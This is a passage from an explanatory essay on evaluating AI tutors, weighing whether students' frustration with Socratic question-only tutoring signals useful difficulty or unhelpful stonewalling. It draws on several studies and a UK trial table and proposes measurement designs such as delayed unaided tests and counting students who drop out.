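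Low motivation and poor help can also reinforce each other. Most messages to Khanmigo were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts. A reply like "idk" gives the tutor little information about what the student misunderstands, so the tutor is more likely to ask something generic, which gives the student less reason to write a fuller message next time. Either side could start this cycle, but the designer can interrupt it by having the tutor ask something easy to answer, such as a choice between 3x − 2 and 3x − 6.

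Factual errors seem to be a smaller problem when an AI tutor has good material. The UK tutors found only five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. In the cybersecurity course, where the AI tutor had no solutions, 20 students cited its wrong or misleading information as a reason for using it less. This gives designers a reason to check a tutor's accuracy before concluding that students left because it withheld too much.

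### Whether frustration is a bad sign

Defenders of demanding tutors can reply that learning is often uncomfortable. A student who has to find her own mistake will probably enjoy the exercise less than one who reads the answer, but may remember the answer better. If so, a designer who removes everything students complain about could end up with a tutor that students like but learn little from.

Some evidence supports this reply. Eastwood and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ahmed and others, in which students found Socratic hints less helpful, less accurate and more time-consuming than other feedback, while experts viewed the hints more favourably. They also cite 2026 work by Tran and others, which found that slower, Socratic conversations led to larger learning gains, especially among students who knew less to begin with. Faster conversations initially helped students who were more advanced,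 but those students retained less.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to how students use a chatbot. Kobler and colleagues applied their measures to 100 conversations in which students learning to write in English had rated ChatGPT's responses. The ratings had almost no correlation (−0.02) with whether the students were exploring ideas, as teachers hope, or just seeking answers. The measures describe behaviour, not learning, so the result does not show that students dislike what helps them.

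But learning from questions doesn't have to be frustrating. The Socratic group in *Turning Errors into Successes* learned more with less frustration. The researchers had predicted that Socratic tutoring would bring no learning benefit and would feel more burdensome because of the extra time and effort, but participants rated it less burdensome and more interesting.

The main difference from a stonewalling tutor may be that these participants could expect to finish, because an explanation followed if they stayed stuck, as in productive failure. A student may find a targeted question just as annoying as an empty one, but the targeted one helps her make progress. In the experiment by Eastwood and colleagues, the Socratic tutor with context got the lowest rating and its students did no better at explaining the bug, so there is no sign that the tutoring they disliked taught them more.

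Designers therefore can't judge from students' frustration alone whether a tutor should give more help. But frustration is a reason to check what students learned and which of them left.

### Telling useful difficulty from stonewalling

The most informative measurement is a test that students take later, without AI, on problems they haven't seen. Bastani and colleagues used an unaided exam for this reason, but in the same session. A test a week or more later would also show whether extra effort improved memory. The study needs a comparison group whose tutor uses the same model and information but gives more specific help after each failure. Otherwise, a low score might only show that the material was hard.

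A designer should invite every student to the test, including those who stopped using the tutor. If a tutor that withholds too much help drives away the students it fails, the ones who remain will make it look better than it is. Eastwood and colleagues analysed 132 of the 254 students who completed the first survey. They excluded students who never used the chatbot, among others. The Socratic tutor with context ended up with the smallest group (30 students) and the direct tutor with context with the largest (37). That difference may be due to chance or missing data, but it is in the direction that would hide a harmful effect of the Socratic tutor.

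The UK trial shows how much this can matter. Its figures for the next unit cover only students who started that unit on the same day. The table compares those figures, using unadjusted results, with a stricter count that treats every session without a same-day next unit as a failure.

| Help received | Sessions | Started the next unit that day | Correct, among those who started it | Correct, among all sessions |
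|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, supervised | 467 | 328 (70%) | 66.8% | 46.9% |
| Human tutor alone | 504 | 376 (75%) | 61.7% | 46.0% |
| Written hint | 3,301 | 2,385 (72%) | 53.3% | 38.5% |

Under the stricter count, LearnLM's lead over human tutors shrinks from 5.1 points to 0.9, because fewer of its students went on to the next unit. This count is too harsh, since many students must have stopped because the lesson or the sequence of units ended. But the platform chose the type of tutoring at random, so these endings should affect both types about equally. The 4-point difference in students who continued could be due to chance, or LearnLM's extra questions could have used up lesson time or put some students off. LearnLM and human tutors both still did much better than written hints.

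Return visits can show whether students think a tutor is worth the effort, but the total number of visits is misleading. Eleven of the cybersecurity students used the tutor less because they had outgrown it, which is a success. Optional tutors also get much of their use just before exams. A better measure is how often students return to the tutor the next time they make a mistake. Comparing two versions over the same weeks controls for the rise in use before exams.

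Use of outside chatbots is harder to measure because students may not admit to it, especially when it is against the rules, as it was in the cybersecurity course. An anonymous survey would probably get more honest answers, and it should ask what the student wanted that the tutor didn't provide. Samples also have to be fairly large. If the true rates were 23% and 12%, an experiment would need about 190 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas Eastwood and colleagues had about 33 per group.

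The trial needs a separate comparison for weaker students, planned before it starts. A question-only tutor might suit a student who nearly understands brackets but fail one who has never learned them, and the average could hide this. Given the findings of Tran and others, we should not assume that weaker students always need faster answers. About a quarter of the students in the programming experiment described themselves as inexperienced, or only about eight per tutor. A trial designed to answer this question would need many more inexperienced students and a pre-test for everyone.

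Suppose a designer compares a question-only tutor with one that follows a hint ladder, and the question-only group complains more and takes longer. If that group does better on a later test, counting every student, and its weaker students do at least as well as the weaker students in the hint-ladder group, the difficulty was probably useful. If the group does no better and more of its students leave or turn to other chatbots, stonewalling is a likely explanation. The transcripts can help confirm this by showing whether students left after questions that gave them nothing new.
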